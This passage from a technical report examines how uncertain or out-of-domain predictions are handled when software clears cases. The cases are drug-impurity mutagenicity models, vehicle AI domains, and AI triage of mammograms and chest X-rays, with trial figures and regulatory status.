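Under Chow's rule, a company should clear compounds with a hazard rate of 8.1% only if a false clearance is less than about 12 times as bad as a laboratory test. At 11.8%, the limit is about 8.5 times. The flag would therefore change the decision only if a false clearance is between about 8.5 and 12 times as bad as a test. In the earlier examples, a false clearance was as bad as 200 reviews. At that ratio, the company would have to refer both groups.

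Some of the 8.1% may be errors in the Ames test itself. Amberg and colleagues point out that repeated tests disagree at a similar rate. But if these errors were equally common in both groups, they could not explain why the flagged compounds did worse.

The selection of compounds is a more serious limitation. Companies have usually tested impurities only when there was a structural alert, so the tested compounds may not be typical of those cleared under M7. The data also pool results from companies that had different shares of mutagens and used different software. If companies with a higher share of mutagens also had a higher share of out-of-domain compounds, the flag would look more informative than it is. If they had a lower share, it would look less informative.

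Nor can the records show how the models handle disputed compounds. Amberg and colleagues asked the companies to leave out equivocal Ames results.

### What reviewers do with flagged compounds

According to figures that Amberg and colleagues cite, 18% of the impurities in new drugs approved in 2016 and 2017 had out-of-domain results. Companies resolved 70% of these cases with expert knowledge and 6% with another model. They tested the impurity or limited its amount in 21%, and did nothing further in 3%.

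A reviewer usually looks for a similar compound with a known test result. In one case, the statistical model's training data lacked a fragment of the impurity, but the drug contained the same fragment and had tested negative. The only difference was an extra hydroxyl group, which is not reactive, so the reviewers cleared the impurity. In another case, a second statistical model gave an inconclusive result for an oxime group. The most similar compounds with this group were mutagens, so the reviewers treated the impurity as one too.

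The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the predictions for 519 impurities between May 2016 and April 2017. Its experts agreed with the models' combined prediction 87% of the time. They changed 2.1% of the negative predictions to positive and 4.2% of the positive ones to negative. Most of the changes were to indeterminate predictions. The experts changed 61% of these to negative and 11% to positive, and left 28% as indeterminate.

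Amberg and colleagues conclude that most indeterminate predictions are not meaningful signals and that reviewers can readily downgrade them. But these figures are counts of reviewers' decisions, so we can't tell from them how many of the cleared impurities would have passed an Ames test. If 23% of indeterminate compounds are mutagens, as in the companies' records when the rules were negative, a perfect reviewer could clear the other 77%. A reviewer who cleared 61% at random would clear as many as the FDA did, and 23% of those would be mutagens.

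Foster and colleagues compared reviews with test results for 17 compounds. Workshop organizers had chosen these compounds because they expected them to be hard for the models to classify. Eight of the compounds were mutagens.

| | Mutagens flagged | Mutagens cleared | Mutagens without a verdict | Harmless compounds flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models combined | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| After expert review | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

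Review reduced both kinds of error, but the reviewers still cleared two mutagens. Seventeen compounds are too few for a reliable estimate, and the reviewers worked for Lhasa Limited, which makes both models.

Two of the three compounds that the models gave no verdict on were mutagens. One of them contained a nitrogen–fluorine group that was absent from both programs' reference compounds, much like the untested ring in Young's example. The reviewers found no test results for similar compounds, but they knew from general chemistry that chemists use this compound to attach fluorine to other molecules, so it might also react with DNA. They refused to clear it, and the Ames test was positive.

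Reviews can also rest on poor comparisons. FDA's 2024 poster *Protecting Public Health Using Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationships and Expert Knowledge* examines 109 requests for advice from the agency's toxicologists. In 14 of them, the argument was that an impurity's alert also occurred in a related compound that had tested negative. Common faults were that the two compounds were not similar enough, that the related compound was in fact mutagenic, or that it had little or no test data. In one example, bulky neighboring atoms may have kept the drug's amine group from becoming harmful, but the impurity's amine group had no such protection.

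### The cost of testing every flagged compound

A company could avoid these judgments by treating every out-of-domain or indeterminate result as positive. Amberg and colleagues object that this would defeat much of the purpose of the models, because companies would have to synthesize and test more impurities or control their amounts, which could delay new drugs.

In their data, 3,585 compounds were outside the statistical model's domain and were either negative under the rules or outside the rules' domain too. Testing them all would have found about 423 mutagens, or one for every 8.5 tests. Testing the compounds that were negative under both the model and the rules would have found one for every 12 tests, so the flag makes the search only slightly more efficient.

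It would have been better to start with the 668 compounds that had an indeterminate statistical result and a negative rule-based result, which would have yielded one mutagen for every 4.3 tests. A company with a limited budget could test those first, then the out-of-domain compounds with a predicted probability above 0.2. An expert could check the rest, which usually costs less than a laboratory test.

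### Rules and practice up to 2026

The current rules do not allow a company to automatically clear an impurity that is outside the domain of one of the two models. EMA requires additional assessment, which may be a comparison with similar tested compounds, an expert's judgment of whether the structure can react with DNA, or a prediction from another model of the same type whose domain includes the impurity.

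The same answer says a mutagenic structure is unlikely to be out-of-domain, because chemists understand well which structures react with DNA. It cites Amberg and colleagues, but their data offer limited support. About 184 of the 1,558 compounds outside both domains were mutagens. Such a compound is therefore probably not a mutagen, but it is more likely to be one than a compound with two negative predictions.

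The UK Committee on Mutagenicity's *COM guidance statement (G11)*, published in February 2026, repeats the claim but recommends a thorough expert review of all predictions, including those from an additional model, because two models may make the same mistake. Ensembles have the same weakness. The statement cites a 2021 study by Jayasekara and colleagues in which experts overturned 75% of out-of-domain results and more than 90% of equivocal ones. As with the FDA's 61%, these high rates do not show that the experts were right.

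European regulators are more cautious about other kinds of harm, such as liver or kidney damage. EMA's *Reflection paper on the qualification of non-mutagenic impurities*, adopted in January 2026, does not treat an out-of-domain prediction as reliable. It calls for expert judgment with supporting evidence, or for a tool with more suitable training data. It does not suggest that compounds outside a model's domain are probably harmless, perhaps because chemists have no comparably complete list of structures that damage organs.

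The models have improved. Honma reports that they detected fewer than half of the mutagens among novel compounds when M7 began, and that the average accuracy of many tools is now about 85%. The figures are not directly comparable, because accuracy also counts correct predictions for harmless compounds.

Updates also change which compounds get a flag. Hasselgren, Bercu and colleagues (2020), in *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions*, ran successive versions of six models on 3,367 compounds that resembled drug impurities. One statistical model produced fewer out-of-domain results after its developers enlarged its training set. Over four to eight years, fewer than 5% of predictions changed from negative to positive in any model, and fewer still when two models were combined. Hasselgren and colleagues recommend rechecking the original predictions before a company applies to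 sell the drug. None of the compounds had Ames results, so the study doesn't show whether the predictions became more accurate.

The next revision of M7 concerns nitrosamines, a group that includes very potent carcinogens. Eglovitch (2025), in *ICH releases guidelines on developing medicines for pregnant population*, reports that ICH has proposed a new addendum on these impurities. In 2018, the blood-pressure drug valsartan turned out to contain the nitrosamine NDMA, which led to a worldwide recall. The acceptable intake of NDMA is about 0.1 micrograms a day, far below the usual 1.5. Better uncertainty estimates would not have prevented the valsartan case, because toxicologists already knew that NDMA was dangerous, and a model can only assess impurities that somebody thinks to enter.

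### Aviation and road vehicles

In drug testing, a model's domain usually depends on whichever compounds were in the training data. Developers of aircraft and vehicles instead start from the intended use, specifying an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and then collecting data to cover it. The European aviation regulator EASA, in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, asks developers to define this domain and monitor whether inputs stay within it. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, also covers defining the expected inputs and monitoring after release.

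The intended domain and the model's own domain are rarely the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain the difference with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the intended domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but a handful of pictures may not be enough for the model to learn it, as with the scarce compound. Even with enough pictures, the model may fail to learn a sign because of how its developers trained it.

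M7 makes a similar distinction without using these terms. Its scope, which excludes peptides, sets the intended domain, and the software flags cases outside the model's limits. A large peptide is outside the intended domain, while an ordinary drug impurity with an unfamiliar ring is within the intended domain but outside the model's limits.

A vehicle also receives its inputs through sensors, so a blurred camera or unusually heavy fog can make a familiar road look unfamiliar. Developers need a monitor that runs during operation to catch this. Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what the system should do immediately after an alarm and how developers will assess and fix the problem. They also want developers to log violations, because these can invalidate the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use. A toxicologist can take days to review a flagged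 impurity, but a car that meets an unknown obstacle has to slow down or stop before anyone can examine the obstacle.

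## Medical screening: studies in which software clears scans

A drug company can still test an impurity that its software has cleared, but a woman whose mammogram is cleared may not be checked again until her next screening, which in many programs is two years later. Trials of such software must therefore have radiologists read the same scans, or follow the women for years, to find the cancers it misses.

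### Declaring low-risk mammograms normal

In many European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram. In a trial in Córdoba, Spain, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested whether software could take over most of this work. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 took part at a routine screening. Of these, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays taken at several angles.

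A program called Transpara gave every scan a risk score from 1 to 10. In the AI strategy, the software cleared scans scoring 1 to 7 as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with its support. The trial was paired, meaning two radiologists also read every scan without AI. Their readings could reveal cancers in scans the software had cleared.

| | Standard reading | AI strategy |
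|---|---|---|
| Scans read by radiologists | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 30 more cancers, but recalled about 220 more women. The relative increase in recalls was 14.8%, above the trial's 5% limit for judging the strategy no worse. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that recalls met the limit, which is inconsistent with these figures.

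The whole gain came from the scans that radiologists read with AI support, because clearing a scan can't find a cancer. The software cleared 19,917 scans, and the standard readings found cancer in 11 of them. If radiologists had also read these scans in the usual way, the AI strategy would have found 239 cancers instead of 228. Clearing therefore avoided about 40,000 readings but missed almost 5% of the cancers that the strategy could have found.

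### Cancers among the cleared scans

Eleven cancers in 19,917 scans is a false clearance rate of 0.055%, or about one in 1,800. By Chow's rule, clearing these scans as a group makes sense if missing a cancer is less than about 1,800 times as bad as having two radiologists read a scan.

ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares the 11 cancers in cleared scans with 54 that radiologists missed without AI. This overstates the performance of Transpara, ScreenPoint's own product, because it leaves out 13 other cancers that the AI strategy missed and standard reading found. Those 13 were in scans that radiologists had read with AI support. The fair comparison is 24 missed cancers with 54, which still favors the AI strategy. ScreenPoint adds that, for 91% of the missed cancers, only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer, which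 suggests that most were hard to see.

Nine of the 11 false clearances were tomosynthesis scans. The workload reductions that Allegretto gives for each type of scan imply that the software cleared about 10,800 digital mammograms and 9,100 tomosynthesis scans, so the false clearance rates were about 0.02% and 0.10%. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so one threshold may not suit both types of scan. The split may also arise because radiologists see more cancers in tomosynthesis, in which case more of the false clearances among the digital mammograms would have gone unnoticed.

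The true number of false clearances may be above 11, because the radiologists could have missed some of the same cancers as the software. Some of these could later be found as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screenings. To find them, researchers would match the cleared women to a cancer registry and recheck the earlier scans of those since diagnosed. In the Swedish trial described below, there were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with standard reading. At that rate, the Spanish group would have about 55. If a fifth of those followed a cleared scan, the number of cancers among the cleared women would double to 22.

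An interval cancer does not prove that the earlier scan was wrongly cleared. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier scans of 46 women with such cancers. They judged that 17% of the cancers were clear misses, 42% had shown minimal signs and 41% had shown none.

Follow-up cannot show which of the two Spanish strategies leads to fewer interval cancers, because every woman had both. That comparison requires separate groups.

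### The Swedish trial, where radiologists read every scan

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or reading with AI. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which is within the trial's preset limit of 20% more. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, and specificity was 98.5% in both.

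These results provide little evidence about using software to clear scans, because the software cleared none on its own. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that one radiologist read each scan the software scored from 1 to 9, and two read each scan it scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and made the final decision.

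The trial does show what the Spanish rule would have missed, since it used the same version of Transpara. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7, and the radiologists found six cancers among them. This rate of 0.02% is about the same as for the Spanish digital mammograms, and the Swedish scans were also digital. But the true rate may be higher, because a single radiologist who knows a scan scored low may look less carefully.

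Scores of 1 to 7 covered 76% of scans in the Swedish trial and 64% in the Spanish one. The expected share was about 70%, because Transpara's makers calibrated the score so that each value would go to about a tenth of scans. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, calls the workload saving a configuration parameter because the operator chooses the threshold. The two trials suggest that the saving also depends on the women screened and the machines used.

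### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are harder to clear in bulk because abnormalities are much more common in them than cancer is in breast screening. For *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner, Müller and colleagues collected X-rays of 1,961 patients from four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists judged 1,231 of them abnormal and 730 normal. Plesner and colleagues then ran a commercial AI tool on the images and set its threshold to reach three levels of sensitivity. The last three columns of the table are calculated from their results.

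| Sensitivity | Normal X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared | Share of all X-rays cleared | Abnormal share of cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | about 1 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | about 12 | 18% | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | about 25 | 21% | 6.1% |

Even at a sensitivity of 98%, about one in 16 cleared X-rays would be abnormal. Lowering the sensitivity from 99% to 98% is a particularly bad trade, because it clears only 41 more normal X-rays along with about 12 more abnormal ones.

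To compare how serious the errors were, Plesner and colleagues set the tool to the same sensitivity as the hospitals' original radiology reports, 87.2%. The tool and the reports then each missed 158 abnormal X-rays. A radiologist who did not know the source of each error graded 27 of the tool's misses and 14 of the reports' misses as critical. When the tool's sensitivity was set to 95.4% or higher, its rate of critical misses was no higher than the reports'.

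RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes some of the critical misses. The tool overlooked a faint rib fracture at all three thresholds, as did the original report. At 98% sensitivity it also cleared a tumor that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, though it would have referred that scan at 99%. Plesner says the tool's errors are severe because, unlike radiologists, it does not consider the patient's situation. If so, some of the uncertainty is aleatoric only because the tool receives nothing but the image, like the classifier without the purity records.

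Experts also disagree about what counts as normal. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out that a normal X-ray may look different in a young, healthy person and an elderly one with chronic lung disease. They want professional bodies or regulators to agree on a definition before hospitals use such systems. Without one, a developer could label an X-ray normal and a hospital could count the same X-ray as a false clearance.

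### Risk scores, unusable images and "ungradable"

Both programs mainly report risk. Transpara gives a score and marks suspicious areas on scans that score 8 to 10. The chest X-ray tool looks for 85 kinds of abnormality, scales its prediction for each, and reports the highest scaled value. Neither score shows whether an image is unlike the training images. An abnormality outside the 85 would raise the chest tool's score only if it resembled one of them.

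Some cases never receive a score. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, the Spanish trial used only Hologic machines and excluded women with breast implants or symptoms of cancer. Its results therefore do not support clearing these women's scans. In Sweden, the software produced no score for 306 of the 39,996 women, and scans it failed to process received standard reading. Plesner and colleagues left out X-rays on which their tool returned an error, so their results do not show how a hospital should handle them.

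The excluded share can be much larger. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study at a screening center in Aberdeen, the software's exclusion criteria ruled out 10.4% of the mammograms it received. A computer fault kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching it. A program that expects software to clear most of its scans needs enough radiologists to read them when the software can't.

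A poor image is more dangerous if it receives a low score, because the software then clears the scan and nobody looks at it. A radiologist who looked might notice that part of the breast is outside the picture and ask for a new one. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues consider automated image-quality checks necessary before any program adopts their strategy.

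Software already clears images in eye screening for people with diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized the first autonomous system, IDx-DR, in 2018. Such systems look for damage to the retina in photographs and can return "ungradable" if the photographs are too poor to judge. They report this doubt about the image separately from the risk of disease. An "ungradable" result is narrower than a novelty score, because a sharp photograph of a rare eye disease is gradable even if the system has never learned to recognize that disease.

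How much an "ungradable" result protects patients depends on what follows it. Suppose 100 patients have eye damage, and the photographs of 15 are ungradable. The system refers 77 of the other 85 and clears eight, so its sensitivity on gradable photographs is 91%. If everyone with ungradable photographs sees a specialist, 92 of the 100 patients get care. If the clinic only asks them to come back and none do, 77 get care, although the system clears the same eight patients in both cases.

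### Using uncertainty to decide who reads a scan

Some researchers also use uncertainty to assign gradable images to radiologists or software. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* compared several ways of dividing this work, using 130,838 mammograms from 35,709 patients. Combining radiologists' decisions with the software's in uncertain cases raised the AUROC to 88.4%, from 83.0% for radiologists alone. In another scenario, the software made the final decision in uncertain cases, the reverse of referring them to a radiologist. The study was retrospective, and its gains came from helping radiologists decide, so they do not show that the remaining cases would be safe to clear unread.

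Toure and Stephens's experiment on retinal photographs comes closest to testing software that clears scans. Even the best uncertainty score left many serious cases graded as safe, so developers should test a score on such cases before relying on it to catch them.

### New hospitals, scanners and software versions

A threshold that is safe at one hospital may be unsafe at another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The software found 54.1% of cancers, including those diagnosed later, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. The study then ran the software at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without letting it affect care. The threshold had to be recalibrated because the new cases differed too much from the earlier ones.

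Roschewitz and colleagues measured a calibration problem on new mammography scanners. If a new scanner lowers every score slightly, the software will clear more scans, even if no single scan looks unusual. A hospital can detect this change by comparing the share of scans at each score with the expected share, but it needs scans with known outcomes to check a new threshold.

Software updates may also change the error rate. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared Transpara 2.1 with version 1.7, which both the Spanish and the Swedish trial used. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the share stayed at about 45%. The update is probably an improvement, but the false clearance rate from Córdoba was measured with version 1.7 and may not apply to version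 2.1.

### What the trials can establish

The Spanish trial tested a whole procedure in one population. The procedure included the eligibility rules, the machines, the threshold and the radiologists who read the other scans. The result supports using that procedure on similar women, at least for cancers that radiologists can see. It cannot show which uncertainty signal made the procedure safe, because only the risk score decided whether to clear a scan. It also does not show that other signals are unnecessary, since a novelty score might have caught some of the 11 missed cancers.

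Researchers could test this on stored scans. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the MASAI mammograms so that they can run updated software on them. Suppose a novelty score flagged 5% of the cleared scans in Córdoba, about 1,000 in all. If it flagged scans at random, it would probably catch at most one of the 11 cancers, with only a 1.5% chance of catching three or more. Catching three would therefore be good evidence that the score adds information. Researchers could test an ensemble's disagreement in the same way, though 11 cancers are too few to compare several scores reliably.

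Once radiologists stop reading cleared scans, the hospital also loses its usual way of finding errors. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans. This would find few errors if false clearances were as rare as in Córdoba, where a random 1% of the 19,917 cleared scans would have had only about a 10% chance of including any of the 11 cancers. Checking all cleared women against a cancer registry would find more, but only after a delay. In the meantime, radiologists could concentrate on cleared scans with scores just below the threshold or with high novelty scores.

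### The rules in late 2026

When Nash and colleagues wrote in April 2026, British law did not allow software to report X-rays autonomously, because the rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the final report. Data protection law also lets patients opt out of significant decisions made solely by a machine, so a hospital would need a second route for those who refuse. In November 2026, the National Health Service began recruiting for a trial of AI in breast screening with 700,000 women, according to Redacción Médica's *La IA afronta su mayor prueba mundial para detectar cáncer de mama* (2026).

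The European Union certifies some autonomous products. Nash and colleagues note that the company Oxipit received the first such certificate, for software that reports chest X-rays with no abnormality. Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the company Vara obtained certification in September 2026 to report normal mammograms in 32 European countries without direct review by a radiologist. ScreenPoint stated in March 2026 that neither Transpara's European certificate nor its American clearance covered autonomous use, so a clinic could not simply adopt the Córdoba strategy.

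The United States has authorized autonomous screening for eye images, but this has not led to authorization for all medical images. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces that designation for software that drafts radiology reports. The designation gives a company more contact with the regulator and faster review, but does not permit it to sell the product.
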